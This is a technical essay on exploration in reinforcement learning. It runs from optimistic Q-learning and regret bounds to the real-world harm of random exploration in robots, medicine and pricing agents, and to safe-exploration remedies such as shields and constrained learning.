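Both examples suit this method because the same action is right in every state. If the right action in the chain alternated from state to state, an agent that held every choice for 20 steps would never get past state 2. Drawing durations at random, with many short ones and a few long ones, protects against this but reduces the gain. The method assumes that useful behaviour often means repeating one action for a while, as when a character walks across a room.

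In tests on 57 Atari games, Dabney and colleagues found that holding random actions improved results on the games that are hard to explore, with little or no loss on the others. For Rainbow, an improved deep Q-network, the median score rose only from 2.26 to 2.30 times human level, because most of the games don't require better exploration. Novelty bonuses often did better on the hard games but significantly reduced performance on the rest. A designer who wants one setting for many tasks therefore has a reason to stay with something close to epsilon-greedy.

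### DeepSea

DeepSea isolates exploration from the other difficulties of Atari games, such as recognising objects on the screen. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid and drops one row at each step, moving one column left or right. A reward of 1 lies in the bottom right corner. Each move right carries a small penalty, and a single move left puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode. The task is similar to the chain but episodic, and it gets harder as the grid gets deeper.

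Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, trained a deep Q-network for about 12,000 episodes at each of five depths, with ε falling from 1 to 0.05 over the first fifth of the training. A run counted as solved if its average return over the last fifth was at least 0.495, about half the maximum. In separate runs at the three greater depths, Luo recorded whether the agent ever reached the reward and compared it with a policy that always acted at random:

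| Depth | Network solved the task | Network ever found the reward | Random policy ever found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 of 15 | – | – |
| 10 | 14 of 15 | – | – |
| 12 | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 100 of 100 |
| 14 | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 75 of 100 |
| 16 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 32 of 100 |

The network was reliable up to depth 10 and solved most runs at depth 12. Beyond that, neither it nor any other algorithm in the test solved a majority of runs. The others included PPO, which solved a majority only at depth 8, and an update rule that another program had discovered.

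The last column matches a simple calculation. If reaching the reward at depth N takes N − 1 correct moves, a random policy should find it within 12,000 episodes about 77% of the time at depth 14 and 31% at depth 16. The network found the reward less often than the random policy did. With only 15 runs, the difference at depth 16 could be due to chance, but the difference at depth 14 is too large for that.

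The ε schedule is probably the cause. After 2,400 episodes only one action in twenty was random, and until the agent finds the reward, its only experience of moving right is a penalty and no reward. The random policy continues to choose every action at random but never uses what it finds, so its success rate at the end of training was zero at every depth.

A longer run would help at smaller depths, but at depth 30 random search would need about 540 million episodes on average to find the reward.

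## Directed exploration as the alternative

Q-learning can cross a long chain quickly without taking any random actions. In the chain of 20 states, a coin-flipping agent needs about 2.1 million steps on average to reach its first reward. If the Q-values start at 1 instead of 0 and the learning rate is 1, an agent that always takes the greedy action needs at most 651 steps.

### Starting values that are too high

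Suppose γ = 0.9, α = 1, and this agent first tries returning from state 1. It receives no reward, so the entry for returning falls from 1 to 0.9. The entry for advancing is still 1, so the agent advances next. Each unrewarded step like this lowers an entry, whereas a table of zeros doesn't change until the agent finds a reward. Researchers call such starting values *optimistic* because they are higher than anything the agent can earn on its way to the goal.

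A step penalty has the same effect. If every step gives a reward of −1 and rewards are not discounted, a table of zeros is optimistic because every route to the goal has a negative total reward. A value of −3 in this table corresponds to γ³ in the discounted version's table. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, shows that the two versions choose exactly the same actions until they reach the goal, provided they break ties the same way.

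An agent that just picks the less-tried action in its current state still needs on the order of 2^N steps in the chain. Optimistic initial values do better because the Q-learning target takes the maximum over the next state's actions. Until the agent tries advancing from state 10, the value of that action stays at its high initial level. This keeps the value of advancing from state 9 high, which in turn does the same for state 8, and so on back to state 1. The agent in state 1 is therefore drawn towards an untried action nine steps away.

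The version with penalties makes it easy to count the steps. Write u(s) for the highest entry in state s. When a greedy agent moves from s to s′, it replaces an entry of u(s) with −1 + u(s′), so the sum of the whole table changes by

−1 + u(s′) − u(s)

Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the u terms cancel when we add up the steps, leaving a fall of 1 per step. But no entry can fall below its true value, which is minus the number of steps to the goal after taking that action. The agent must therefore reach the goal before the sum of the table falls below the sum of the true values.

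In the chain, the true value is −(N − k + 1) for advancing from state k and −(N + 1) for returning from any state. Summed over all states, these values come to −1.5N(N + 1), or −630 for N = 20. Returning from state 1 leaves the agent where it is, so the terms may not cancel there. This allows up to 21 more steps, giving the limit of 651. For N = 10, the limit is 176 steps. An agent that breaks every tie in favour of returning takes 90 steps at that length, while one that chooses by coin flip takes 2,046 on average.

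### The reply to Whitehead

Whitehead's exponential result assumed a table that starts at zero and a reward only at the goal. Koenig and Simmons replied that changing either assumption makes the search time polynomial. In a problem with n states, Q-learning then reaches the goal in O(n³) steps. The exponent follows from the count above. If no two actions in a state lead to the same place, the table has at most n² entries, and each can fall by at most about n, so the total fall is at most about n³.

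The result requires deterministic actions, a learning rate of 1, an agent that always acts greedily, and a state space in which every state can be reached from every other. It covers only reaching the goal for the first time, not finding the shortest route. However, Koenig and Simmons give a two-way variant of Q-learning that finds the shortest routes from all states with no higher order of complexity.

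No method that starts without knowledge of the environment can improve on n³ in the worst case. In *Exploration with and without a Map*, Koenig and Simmons construct a problem in which any such method can need (n³ − n)/6 steps, because nearly every new action sends the agent back through states it already knows. Remembering a map does help in other problems. In one example with 101 states, Q-learning can need 62,475 steps, while a version that looks up the shortest known path to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

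Random outcomes are a more serious problem. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0, while another always gives 0.5. Both entries start at 1, and α = 1/n. The first update of an entry has a learning rate of 1, so it erases the optimistic value. If the better action gives 0 on its first try, which happens 40% of the time, its entry drops to 0 and a greedy agent never tries it again. Koenig extends the n³ bound to uncertain outcomes only for a variant of Q-learning that always assumes the worst possible next state.

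### Delayed Q-learning

To cope with randomness, Delayed Q-learning, from 2006, starts with optimistic values but updates an entry only after the agent has tried the action m times, with m of order 1/ξ². It then replaces the old value with the average of the last m targets, so a single unlucky try can't make the agent give up on a good action.

This gave Q-learning a polynomial guarantee without a simulator and without a model of the environment. For rewards between 0 and 1, Strehl and colleagues bound the number of steps on which the agent's policy is more than ξ below optimal by the order of

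SA/(ξ⁴(1−γ)⁸)

ignoring logarithms. They also analyse R-MAX, an optimistic method that estimates the transition probabilities and plans with them. Its bound, S²A/(ξ³(1−γ)⁶), is better for long horizons but worse for many states. With γ = 0.99 and ξ = 1, Delayed Q-learning has the smaller bound only above about 10,000 states.

Better starting values reduce the bound further. For Delayed Q-learning, the bound depends on how far the starting entries lie above the optimal values, summed over the whole table. A designer who can rule out high returns in some states can therefore set those entries lower, which leaves the agent less to correct through experience. Every starting value must still be at or above the true value, or the guarantee no longer holds.

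Waiting for m tries still wastes information. In *Q-learning with UCB Exploration is Sample Efficient for Infinite-Horizon MDP*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2019) construct a problem in which Delayed Q-learning makes on the order of 1/ξ³ mistakes. Their algorithm learns from every step and makes at most on the order of SA/(ξ²(1−γ)⁷) mistakes. It uses bonuses for rarely tried actions, an approach that first produced strong guarantees for episodic tasks.

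### Bonuses that shrink with experience

The algorithm in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* keeps a separate table for each of the H steps of an episode, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting. All entries start at H, the largest possible return. The agent always takes the greedy action. After its t-th try of action a in state s at step h, it makes the update

Qₕ(s,a) ← (1 − α)Qₕ(s,a) + α[r + Vₕ₊₁(s′) + b]

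α = (H + 1)/(H + t)

b = c√(H³ι/t)

Here Vₕ₊₁(s′) is the highest entry for the next state, capped at H, c is a constant, and ι is a logarithmic factor that grows with the size of the problem, the length of the run and the confidence required. The *bonus* b and the average target together form an upper confidence bound (UCB), which the true value is unlikely to exceed.

The learning rate gives little weight to early targets, which are too high because they use the optimistic entries of the next step. With H = 10, the first 50 of 100 tries end up with only 0.08% of the total weight, compared with half under α = 1/t. This also makes the average noisier, since it effectively rests on the last t/H tries or so. The sampling error of an average of that many returns, each at most H, is about H/√(t/H) = √(H³/t), which determines the size of the bonus.

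With high probability, no Q-table entry ever falls below its true value. At the last step of an episode, the bonus covers the sampling error. At the step before, the target uses an estimate of the next step's value that is not too low, and a bonus again covers the sampling error. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step.

Suppose the table's optimistic value for the start of an episode is 6, so the optimal policy can't be worth more than 6. If the agent's policy earns 5.8 on average, it loses at most 0.2. If it earns only 2, some entries along its route must have been much too high. The agent has just visited those entries, so their bonuses shrink and their values come down. A poor episode therefore helps correct the overestimates that led to it, and poor episodes can't continue for long.

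The regret bound comes from adding up the bonuses. Over n tries of one action they are proportional to

1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√n < 2√n

In T episodes, the SA entries for a given step share T visits, and the total is largest when they share them equally, at about 2√(SAT). Multiplying by √H³ for the size of the bonus and by H for the steps in an episode gives regret of order

√(H⁵SAT)

ignoring logarithms. (The paper lets T count steps instead of episodes, which removes one factor of H.) Errors also grow as they pass from one step back to the previous one, but this learning rate limits the growth to a factor of 1 + 1/H per step, or less than 2.72 over the whole episode. With α = 1/t, the corresponding factor would grow like log T at every step, and H such factors would multiply.

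A more complicated bonus, based on the observed variance of the next state's value, reduces the regret to √(H⁴SAT) in long runs. No algorithm can do better than √(H³SAT) in the worst case, and variants of Q-learning have since reached that rate, according to the comparison in *Q-learning with Posterior Sampling* (Agrawal, Agrawal and Azati, 2025). For unmodified Q-learning with random exploration, the best regret exponent for the number of steps is close to 9/10, but that result is for discounted problems. Delayed Q-learning, translated to episodes, has regret of order T^(4/5). Leaving out all other factors, T^(4/5) is about 63,000 over a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √T.

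These guarantees matter most when the horizon is long. Consider a chain of N states with episodes of N steps, where an agent can lose at most 1 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for N = 10 the bound √(H⁵SAT) falls below an average loss of 1 per episode only after 2 million episodes, while coin flips find the reward in about 1,024. By the same calculation, the guarantee needs fewer episodes than coin flipping once the chain has 31 states. The gap then widens quickly, because the number of episodes grows as N⁶ for the guarantee and as 2^N for coin flipping.

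The agent may do much better than its bound, but the bonuses are large enough to slow it down too. With H = 10, c = 1 and ι = 20, an action's bonus exceeds the largest possible return until the agent has tried that action about 200 times. Until then, visit counts influence its choices far more than rewards do. A designer can use a smaller c but risks losing the guarantee.

### Random values, held for a whole episode

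In *posterior sampling*, known in bandits as Thompson sampling, an agent draws a plausible value for each action at random instead of assuming the highest plausible value. The draws vary widely for actions it has rarely tried and hardly at all for familiar ones.

In the chain, the timing of the draws matters a great deal. Suppose N = 10 and the agent has tried everything except advancing from state 10. If it adds fresh noise to its table entries at every step, and the noise favours advancing half the time, it makes all ten advances in a row with probability 1/1,024. Suppose instead it draws one value for the untried action before the episode starts, works out what that value implies for all earlier states, and follows the resulting table to the end. If the draw is high enough, which might also happen half the time, advancing is the greedy action in all ten states. At that rate, the agent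 takes two episodes on average to try the untried action.

Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) adds noise to the recorded rewards and refits the action values to all past data, so noise in a distant state also changes the values of the states that lead there. Refitting takes a lot of computation and storage. A related method, PSRL, draws an entire MDP from the agent's current beliefs and acts optimally for it during one episode. Belomestny and colleagues point out that the original regret bound for PSRL is an average over the problems the agent considers possible beforehand. The method could therefore still learn slowly on particular problems, and later versions added optimism to cover them.

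Q-learning does not refit its table, which makes it harder to keep the noise consistent across steps. Agrawal and colleagues analyse a version in which the agent draws a value for each action at every step, from a normal distribution centred on the table's entry with a variance proportional to 1/(n + 1) after n tries. If targets also used single draws, an optimistic value at one step would depend on optimistic draws at all later steps. If each draw had a 16% chance of being optimistic, ten in a row would all be optimistic about once in 100 million attempts. Taking the highest of several draws everywhere would solve this, but Agrawal and colleagues expect that errors would then grow exponentially with the episode length H.

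Agrawal and colleagues' solution is to use a single draw to choose the action. For the target, they use the highest of several draws, all taken for the action with the best entry in the next state. The regret is of order √(H⁵SAT), the same as with the simpler bonus. In preliminary experiments on a chain, a version with single draws throughout did better than both this method and the bonus method, but they could not prove a regret bound for it.

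*Provably Efficient and Agile Randomized Q-Learning* (Wang, Xu and Chi, 2025) randomises the learning rate instead. The agent keeps several tables and updates each with its own random α, which averages roughly H/t after t tries, so the tables weight the same experiences differently. The chain is deterministic, so there the tables can differ only in how much of the optimistic starting value and the early, inflated targets they retain. The algorithm uses the highest value among the tables, and mixes in a second set that changes more slowly so that the optimism doesn't fade too soon.

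This method also has regret of order √(H⁵SAT). If the best action in every state beats the others by at least a fixed gap, its regret grows only as a power of log T. Wang and colleagues report that it consistently did better than earlier bonus-based and randomised versions of Q-learning on standard exploration benchmarks. It updates its policy after every step, whereas the earlier randomised method with a proven guarantee discarded data between stages and learned slowly in practice. Both 2025 methods get their guarantees by building optimism into the targets, which makes them more similar to bonus-based methods than their names suggest. Neither follows one random table for a whole episode.

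### When there is nothing to count

All of these methods need a measure of how uncertain the agent's estimate is for each action, and in a table a visit count is enough. In a video game or a robot's camera images, almost every state is new, so nearly every count would be 0 or 1. The agent then needs an estimate of uncertainty that carries over between similar states. Optimistic starting values are hard to preserve in a neural network too, because training on familiar states can lower the estimates for states the agent has never seen.

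A common approach is to train several networks, or one network with several random variations, and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) examines why this works inconsistently and identifies problems at three points.

The disagreement between networks can vanish where there are no data. In a simple curve-fitting task, ten ordinary networks made similar predictions in the gaps between groups of training points, where their predictions should have differed. Networks combined with fixed random networks, a standard way to keep predictions different, also made similar predictions there. A fixed random function with a chosen length scale, which sets how quickly the function varies, kept the uncertainty high away from the data.

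With bootstrapping, the fixed random function enters both the current estimate and the target, so the difference between its values in successive states acts like noise in the reward. Diaz-Bone and colleagues reduced this effect by training separate parts of the network on the reward and on the uncertainty.

Finally, the goal of exploration keeps changing, because a place stops being interesting once the agent has been there. Networks can lose their ability to adapt to such changes. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, a growing share of the network's units went dormant and exploration eventually stalled. Periodically moving the weights part of the way towards new random values kept the agent exploring.

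With all three remedies, the DEVOTE algorithm reached more new states and earned more reward on average than strong competing exploration methods, both with and without a learned model. This is good evidence that uncertainty can guide exploration in large problems, but the tasks were simulated control problems, and the method has no regret bound like those for tabular methods. It also has more parameters to tune than epsilon-greedy, including the length scale, the strength of the resets and the weight on uncertainty. Using a length scale assumes that distance between states measures their similarity well, which is doubtful for raw images.

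### Directed exploration is not cautious

An optimistic agent treats an action it has never tried as the best one available. Suppose one of four actions in a state would break a robot. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that already prefers another action takes the harmful one on 2.5% of its visits to that state. An optimistic agent chooses the harmful action because it is untried, and with bonuses of the size above, it may repeat the action many times before learning that it is bad.

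The guarantees allow for this because they assume that no mistake is permanent. Koenig and Simmons assume that the agent can reach every state from every other, and the bonus method assumes that the environment resets after each episode. The regret bound doesn't rule it out either, because it counts a disastrous episode as at most H lost units of reward, however much the robot costs to replace.

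## Harm from random actions in real systems, and ways to limit it

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and chooses among ten actions, one of which is harmful. With ε = 0.05, exploration alone takes the harmful action about

10,000 × 0.05 / 10 = 50

times a day, or roughly 18,000 times a year. Learning doesn't lower this figure. The harmful action may have had the lowest entry in the table since the first hour, but the random draw ignores the table. Cutting ε to 0.001 reduces the count to one a day. It also leaves every other inferior action with one random try a day. A decaying ε lowers the daily count over time, but any schedule that lets the agent try every action infinitely often also makes it take the harmful one infinitely often.

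### Walking beside a cliff

The danger in that example doesn't depend on what the agent learns, but in Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking task, learning brings the agent closer to the danger. The agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and has to reach the bottom right corner. The ten cells between those corners are a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, but stepping into the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Rewards are not discounted, so the best route is the shortest one, which runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 steps.

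Sutton and Barto ran Q-learning and SARSA on this task with ε = 0.1. Q-learning learned the route along the edge. SARSA, whose targets include the agent's own exploratory moves, learned a longer route further up the grid. Q-learning found the values of the optimal policy but earned less reward than SARSA during training because it kept falling off.

With four actions, the agent moves down by chance in 2.5% of its visits to a cell beside the cliff. Ignoring detours, the probability of at least one fall while it passes all ten cells is

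1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

After a fall the agent has to try again, so it averages about 0.29 falls per completed episode and loses about 29 in reward. Walking one row higher would take two extra steps. From there the agent falls only if it moves down at random twice in a row, assuming its greedy action after the first slip is to step back up. The chance of that over the whole passage is about 0.6%. By this rough calculation, the route along the edge is better only if ε is below about 0.008.

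The optimal policy can be a poor one to explore from because Q* is calculated as if every later action will be the best one. Keeping away from a hazard then has no value, so a route that is two steps shorter scores higher even if it runs right beside the hazard. If the floor were slippery, Q* would account for the slips, because they are part of the environment, and would leave out only the agent's own random moves.

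Q-learning would learn the same route along the edge even if the penalty for falling were a million. A larger penalty lowers the entry for stepping down from the edge, which is already about −113, but doesn't affect the entry for moving right. Q-learning would still step down at random on 2.5% of its visits to each cell along the edge, while SARSA would learn a route further from it.

SARSA learns caution from experience, so it has accidents too. In *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*, Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) trained SARSA and Q-learning on three simulated grids with a moving obstacle, using ε = 0.2 for 2,000 episodes. SARSA hit the obstacle less often than Q-learning on every grid, but even on the easiest one it collided about 184 times per run.

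### Harm that cannot be undone

The simulated walker can try again after every fall. If the first fall destroyed it, a walker that followed the edge with ε = 0.1 would have only about an 8% chance of completing ten episodes.

The convergence theorem requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state. This is impossible once a robot breaks or a patient is injured, because no later action leads back to the state before the accident. Yet under any schedule for ε that meets the requirement, an agent that keeps returning to a state will eventually take every action there, including a fatal one. Decaying ε faster may prevent the fatal action, but it may also keep the agent from finding a better action than the one it currently prefers.

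An operator with many copies of the system, such as robots or patients, can replace each one that is harmed and pool the data. The Q-table may then converge, because each replacement serves as a reset. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the operator loses each time, which convergence proofs don't take into account.

### Robots that fall while learning

Real robots fall while they learn. *A Walk in the Park* (2022) describes a four-legged robot that learned to walk in about 20 minutes without a simulator. It needed fewer than 20,000 samples, or about 17 minutes of data. Much of the remaining time went on interruptions such as setting the robot back on its feet. The robot explored through a randomised policy rather than epsilon-greedy, but its early movements were equally uninformed, and at first it mostly shuffled backwards.

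Falls don't always cause damage. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) reports 38 falls of a two-legged robot on surfaces including concrete pavements and unpaved roads. Two falls led to hardware failures, from loose screws and glue, and after most of the others the robot was ready again within 3 to 5 seconds. The falls apparently happened during tests of a policy trained in simulation, so they show how well a light robot survives falling but don't measure how often exploration causes falls.

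Damage can be more serious in larger machines. *SafeFall* (2025) warns that falls can cause catastrophic damage to the sensors, actuators and structure of full-scale humanoid robots. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which introduced simulated tests for safe learning, gives the hypothetical example of a factory arm that flails at random when training starts and could hit people working nearby. None of the real cases in this section involved an injury to a person, but they come from research teams that expected their robots to fall, and they can't be used to estimate how often accidents happen elsewhere.

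### Experiments on people

When the agent's actions affect people, each random action is a small experiment on someone. If the earlier bandit with success rates of 0.6 and 0.5 were a choice between two treatments, an agent with ε = 0.1 would keep giving some patients the worse treatment long after the evidence showed which was better. About 50 fewer patients in every 10,000 would recover than if all of them received the better treatment.

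A clinical trial also assigns treatments at random, but with safeguards that epsilon-greedy lacks. Doctors must be uncertain which treatment is better, patients must agree to take part after learning about the risks, and a committee can stop the trial once one treatment is clearly better. With a constant ε, the agent never stops randomising, even after the uncertainty has gone. To meet the standard of a trial, a designer would have to limit the random choice to treatments that doctors consider reasonable for that patient, tell patients that their treatment may be chosen at random, give standard care to those who refuse, and end exploration when there is enough evidence. If the patients who refuse differ from those who agree, the agent's estimates may not apply to them.

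Entezami and colleagues write that reinforcement learning has seen limited use in medicine and driving partly because it can make dangerous and irreversible mistakes. They warn of this risk but give no case of an injured patient.

With recommendations the stakes are usually lower, and people rarely give specific consent. A news site that shows a random headline to one visitor in twenty risks losing a click. But even mild experiments can cause disputes. For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed how many emotional posts appeared in the news feeds of 689,003 users without asking them individually. After the results appeared in 2014, the journal published an editorial expression of concern about consent. That was a single planned experiment with no learning agent, whereas a recommender system with ε above zero runs experiments of this kind continually, and its designer decides which items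 it can try.

### Pricing agents and the time they need

Economists have studied pricing agents mainly because they might learn to collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two competing firms that set prices with epsilon-greedy Q-learning. Each firm chose among 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, so its table had 225 states and 3,375 entries. Once the agents had settled, their profits were 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. If one firm cut its price, the other typically cut its own for a while and then returned to the higher price.

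At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, ε fell as e^(−t/100,000), and the agents took an average of 850,000 periods to settle. After 100,000 periods, they were still drawing 37% of their prices at random. Each agent drew about 100,000 random prices over a whole run. If firms changed their prices every hour, learning would take about 97 years, including more than 11 years' worth of random prices. Even with a new price every five minutes, it would take about eight years.

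The table's size alone doesn't explain the delay. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that 67,500 random choices would be enough to visit each entry 20 times on average. But an agent can't learn to cooperate with a rival that prices at random, because that rival doesn't reward high prices or punish low ones. Both agents must explore rarely enough to respond to each other, and by then each table entry gets few random visits.

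Customers pay part of the cost of this exploration, because random prices in the simulations are higher on average than competitive ones. The firms' profits therefore start out fairly high, before any collusion has developed. The range of allowed prices also limits the firms' losses. It runs from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and calculating those two prices requires the demand function, which the agents supposedly don't know. A firm that had to guess the range could lose far more from a random price.

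den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, reexamined the algorithm in a simpler market with two possible prices. They found that it converged to collusion very slowly and often not at all, and that a simple alternative pricing rule could do better. The final version of *Artificial Collusion*, published in June 2026, concludes that Q-learning can learn collusion "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". The discount factor shows why. At the 0.95 per period that Calvano and colleagues used, profit 90 periods ahead counts for less than 1% of profit now, so a gain after 850,000 periods is worth nothing to the firm.

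Calvano and colleagues saw reason for an "alarm bell", but den Boer and colleagues see no immediate reason for alarm. The two groups disagree less about the drawbacks of exploration, since Calvano and colleagues themselves treat the time scale as an open problem. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also calls real-time Q-learning impractical in actual markets, though it cites evidence that companies use such algorithms in their pricing systems.

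Newer algorithms learn to collude faster. Frick tested a method that uses neural networks to estimate values for neighbouring prices together and learns how much to vary its prices. It could reach collusion in about 50,000 periods, which is about six years if prices change hourly. In 36% of the tests, the agents had also learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable.

All of these are simulations. For real markets, Frick cites a study of German petrol stations. Average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors adopted pricing algorithms too, but did not change significantly when only one station did. This is evidence that algorithmic pricing harms customers, but it doesn't show that random exploration or Q-learning caused the harm. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) says the biggest current limitation is that researchers don't know which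 pricing algorithms companies use. It also criticises judging algorithms by their eventual outcomes, because this ignores losses during exploration.

### What a designer must know in advance

Each way of limiting harm replaces some of the agent's trial and error with knowledge from elsewhere:

| Remedy | Harm it can prevent | Knowledge needed beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Accidents in early learning | A realistic model of the environment |
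| Logged data | New accidents during learning | Records that cover the relevant actions |
| Removing actions | Harm from a single action | Which actions are harmful, and in which states |
| Shield that overrides the agent | Accidents that become visible a few steps ahead | Signs of danger and a safe fallback |
| Constrained learning | Frequent accidents, where a few are tolerable | A measure of harm and an acceptable rate |
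| Model-based safe exploration | Accidents from actions with unknown effects | A safe starting policy, the costs, and limits on how suddenly effects can change |

### Simulators and logged data

In a simulator, the agent can fall hundreds of thousands of times without damaging a real machine. The designer can then set ε to zero on the real machine, which removes the random actions but also prevents the agent from correcting for the simulator's errors. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) indicates how much that can matter. A four-legged robot had to balance on two legs by making small jumps. It managed one jump with a policy trained only in simulation and up to four after further learning on the hardware.

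A pricing agent trained in advance has not learned how its actual competitor behaves. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained agents with new opponents and switched exploration off, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profits. It then recovered to slightly below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Training in advance therefore avoids most of the random pricing, although what an agent learns about one rival transfers poorly to another.

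Because Q-learning is off-policy, it can also learn from logs without causing new accidents. The danger is that the learned values can be wrong for actions the logs don't contain. Suppose the logs come from an agent on the cliff grid that never stepped off the edge, and the table starts at zero. Every action in the logs gets a negative value because each step has a reward of -1, while the entry for stepping into the cliff stays at 0. A greedy agent using this table would walk off the cliff on its first move.

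One remedy is to restrict both the agent's choice and the maximum in the target to actions that occur in the logs. The agent then can't do better than those actions allow. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) add in *SafeExplorer* that collecting the data involved failures of its own. They prefer logged data when suitable records already exist, and online learning with a safety controller when such a controller is easier to obtain.

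### Removing actions and overriding them

A designer who knows which action is harmful can remove it from the list of allowed actions, which cuts the 50 harmful actions a day to none. In the cliff example, if the agent can't move down from the edge or right from the start, it can follow the shortest route at any ε without falling. The list has to depend on the state, because moving down is the correct last step to the goal.

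In many tasks no single action is harmful in itself. A robot loses its balance over several steps, and a position may be dangerous only at certain speeds. A *shield* detects such situations and replaces the agent's chosen action.

Entezami and colleagues let an agent explore a smaller practice grid with ε = 0.6, recorded the states that came within two steps of a collision, and trained a classifier to recognise them. On the three new grids, a handwritten safe policy took over whenever the classifier detected danger, and either waited or moved out of the obstacle's path.

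| Episodes ending in a collision | Grid 1 | Grid 2 | Grid 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 28.7% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Q-learning with shield | 6.2% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| SARSA | 17.0% | 10.1% | 9.2% |
| SARSA with shield | 1.1% | 0.9% | 2.7% |

The shielded agents also reached the goal more often. Part of the gain may be unrelated to recognising danger, because only the safe policy could stand still. On the first grid, shielded Q-learning still collided about 124 times in 2,000 episodes. The classifier was right 92% of the time in its tests. Entezami and colleagues advise against relying on the method alone in sensitive areas such as medicine. The method also needs a practice area where collisions are harmless and the obstacle moves in much the same way as in the real environment.

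Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, tested a shield on a real four-legged robot. A recovery policy took control when the robot was close to falling. It returned control once an approximate model of the robot's motion predicted that the learning policy would stay out of danger for a set number of steps. In 115 minutes on the hardware, the robot fell four times, all while learning to balance on two legs. It never fell while learning an energy-saving gait or a narrow "catwalk" gait. In simulation, the method led to 48.6% fewer falls on average than earlier methods.

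As the robot learned the energy-saving gait, the share of time the shield was active dropped from 20% to nearly zero. For two-legged balance it dropped only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the recovery policy still controlled the robot for most of the session. The team also had to supply the motion model, a working recovery policy and a definition of danger, which they adjusted on the real robot while it followed a random policy.

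A designer also has to decide what the agent should learn when the shield overrides an action. Suppose a shield on the cliff grid replaces every step off the edge with a step up. If the program records the step up, Q-learning's table stays correct for that action, but the agent learns nothing about stepping off. If it records the proposed step off the edge, the agent learns that this action is only two points worse than moving right. That is accurate as long as the shield stays on, but dangerous if anyone removes it. Yang and colleagues recorded the proposed action but subtracted a penalty each time, so that the robot learned to avoid triggering the shield.

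Such interventions distort the update more directly in methods that learn only from their current policy's actions. SafeExplorer corrects this in PPO. It leaves the recovery controller's actions out of the part of the update that adjusts the policy, but still counts the rewards that follow. On three simulated robots, it had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls during training than ordinary PPO, with equal or better final reward. Each robot needed a recovery controller that already worked, and on one robot 8.7% of the controller's interventions still ended in a fall. Daneshmand and colleagues do not present the method as ready for hardware, because learning from scratch would still take more experience than is practical to collect on a real robot.

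### Constrained learning

For some harms, the realistic aim is a low rate. *Constrained learning* gives the agent a cost signal separate from the reward and sets a limit on the expected cost per episode. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning*, proposed it as the standard way to formulate safe exploration. A common method maximises

expected reward − λ × expected cost

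and raises λ whenever the cost is above the limit. OpenAI explains this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine and sets it too low, reckless driving can pay. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine until the car meets it.

Safety Gym is a simulated benchmark for algorithms that learn under a limit on safety violations. It combines three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty, and records a violation when a robot runs into clutter. In the first results, methods that adjust a penalty for violations did better than Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which tries to respect the limit on violations at each update of the policy. An earlier study had found the opposite.

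A limit on average cost still allows some harm. If the limit is one collision per 1,000 trips, a system that makes 10,000 trips a day can average ten collisions a day without exceeding it. The agent can also exceed the limit during training, even if its final policy stays within it, because it usually has to incur costs before it can learn to avoid them.

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measured this second gap with five algorithms. In one set of simulated tasks, the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a circle, but each step inside a forbidden zone incurs a cost of 1. For algorithms that learn only from their current policy, the longest stretches of unsafe steps generally came in the first third of training. The off-policy algorithms showed no such improvement. In one task, an off-policy algorithm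 ended with a policy that incurred no cost, yet in the worst tenth of its training runs during the final third, the longest unsafe stretch averaged 57% of the episode. Each result comes from only three repetitions, but that is enough to show that a test of the finished policy can miss nearly all the harm done during training.

### Safe exploration with a learned model

An agent can avoid some accidents without first experiencing them if it can predict where its actions lead. On the cliff grid, an agent that has moved down safely from many upper cells could predict that the same move at the edge would take it into the cliff, but it would still need to know that the cliff is dangerous.

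*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for robots and other systems with continuous movements. The agent learns a model of how its actions change the state and measures the model's uncertainty. It considers a policy safe only if the expected cost stays below the limit under every model that fits the data. It first follows the safe policy whose results it can predict least well. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, so the agent can accept more policies as safe. After a set number of episodes, it turns to earning reward. Unlike an agent with bonuses for rarely tried actions, it explores only with policies it already considers safe.

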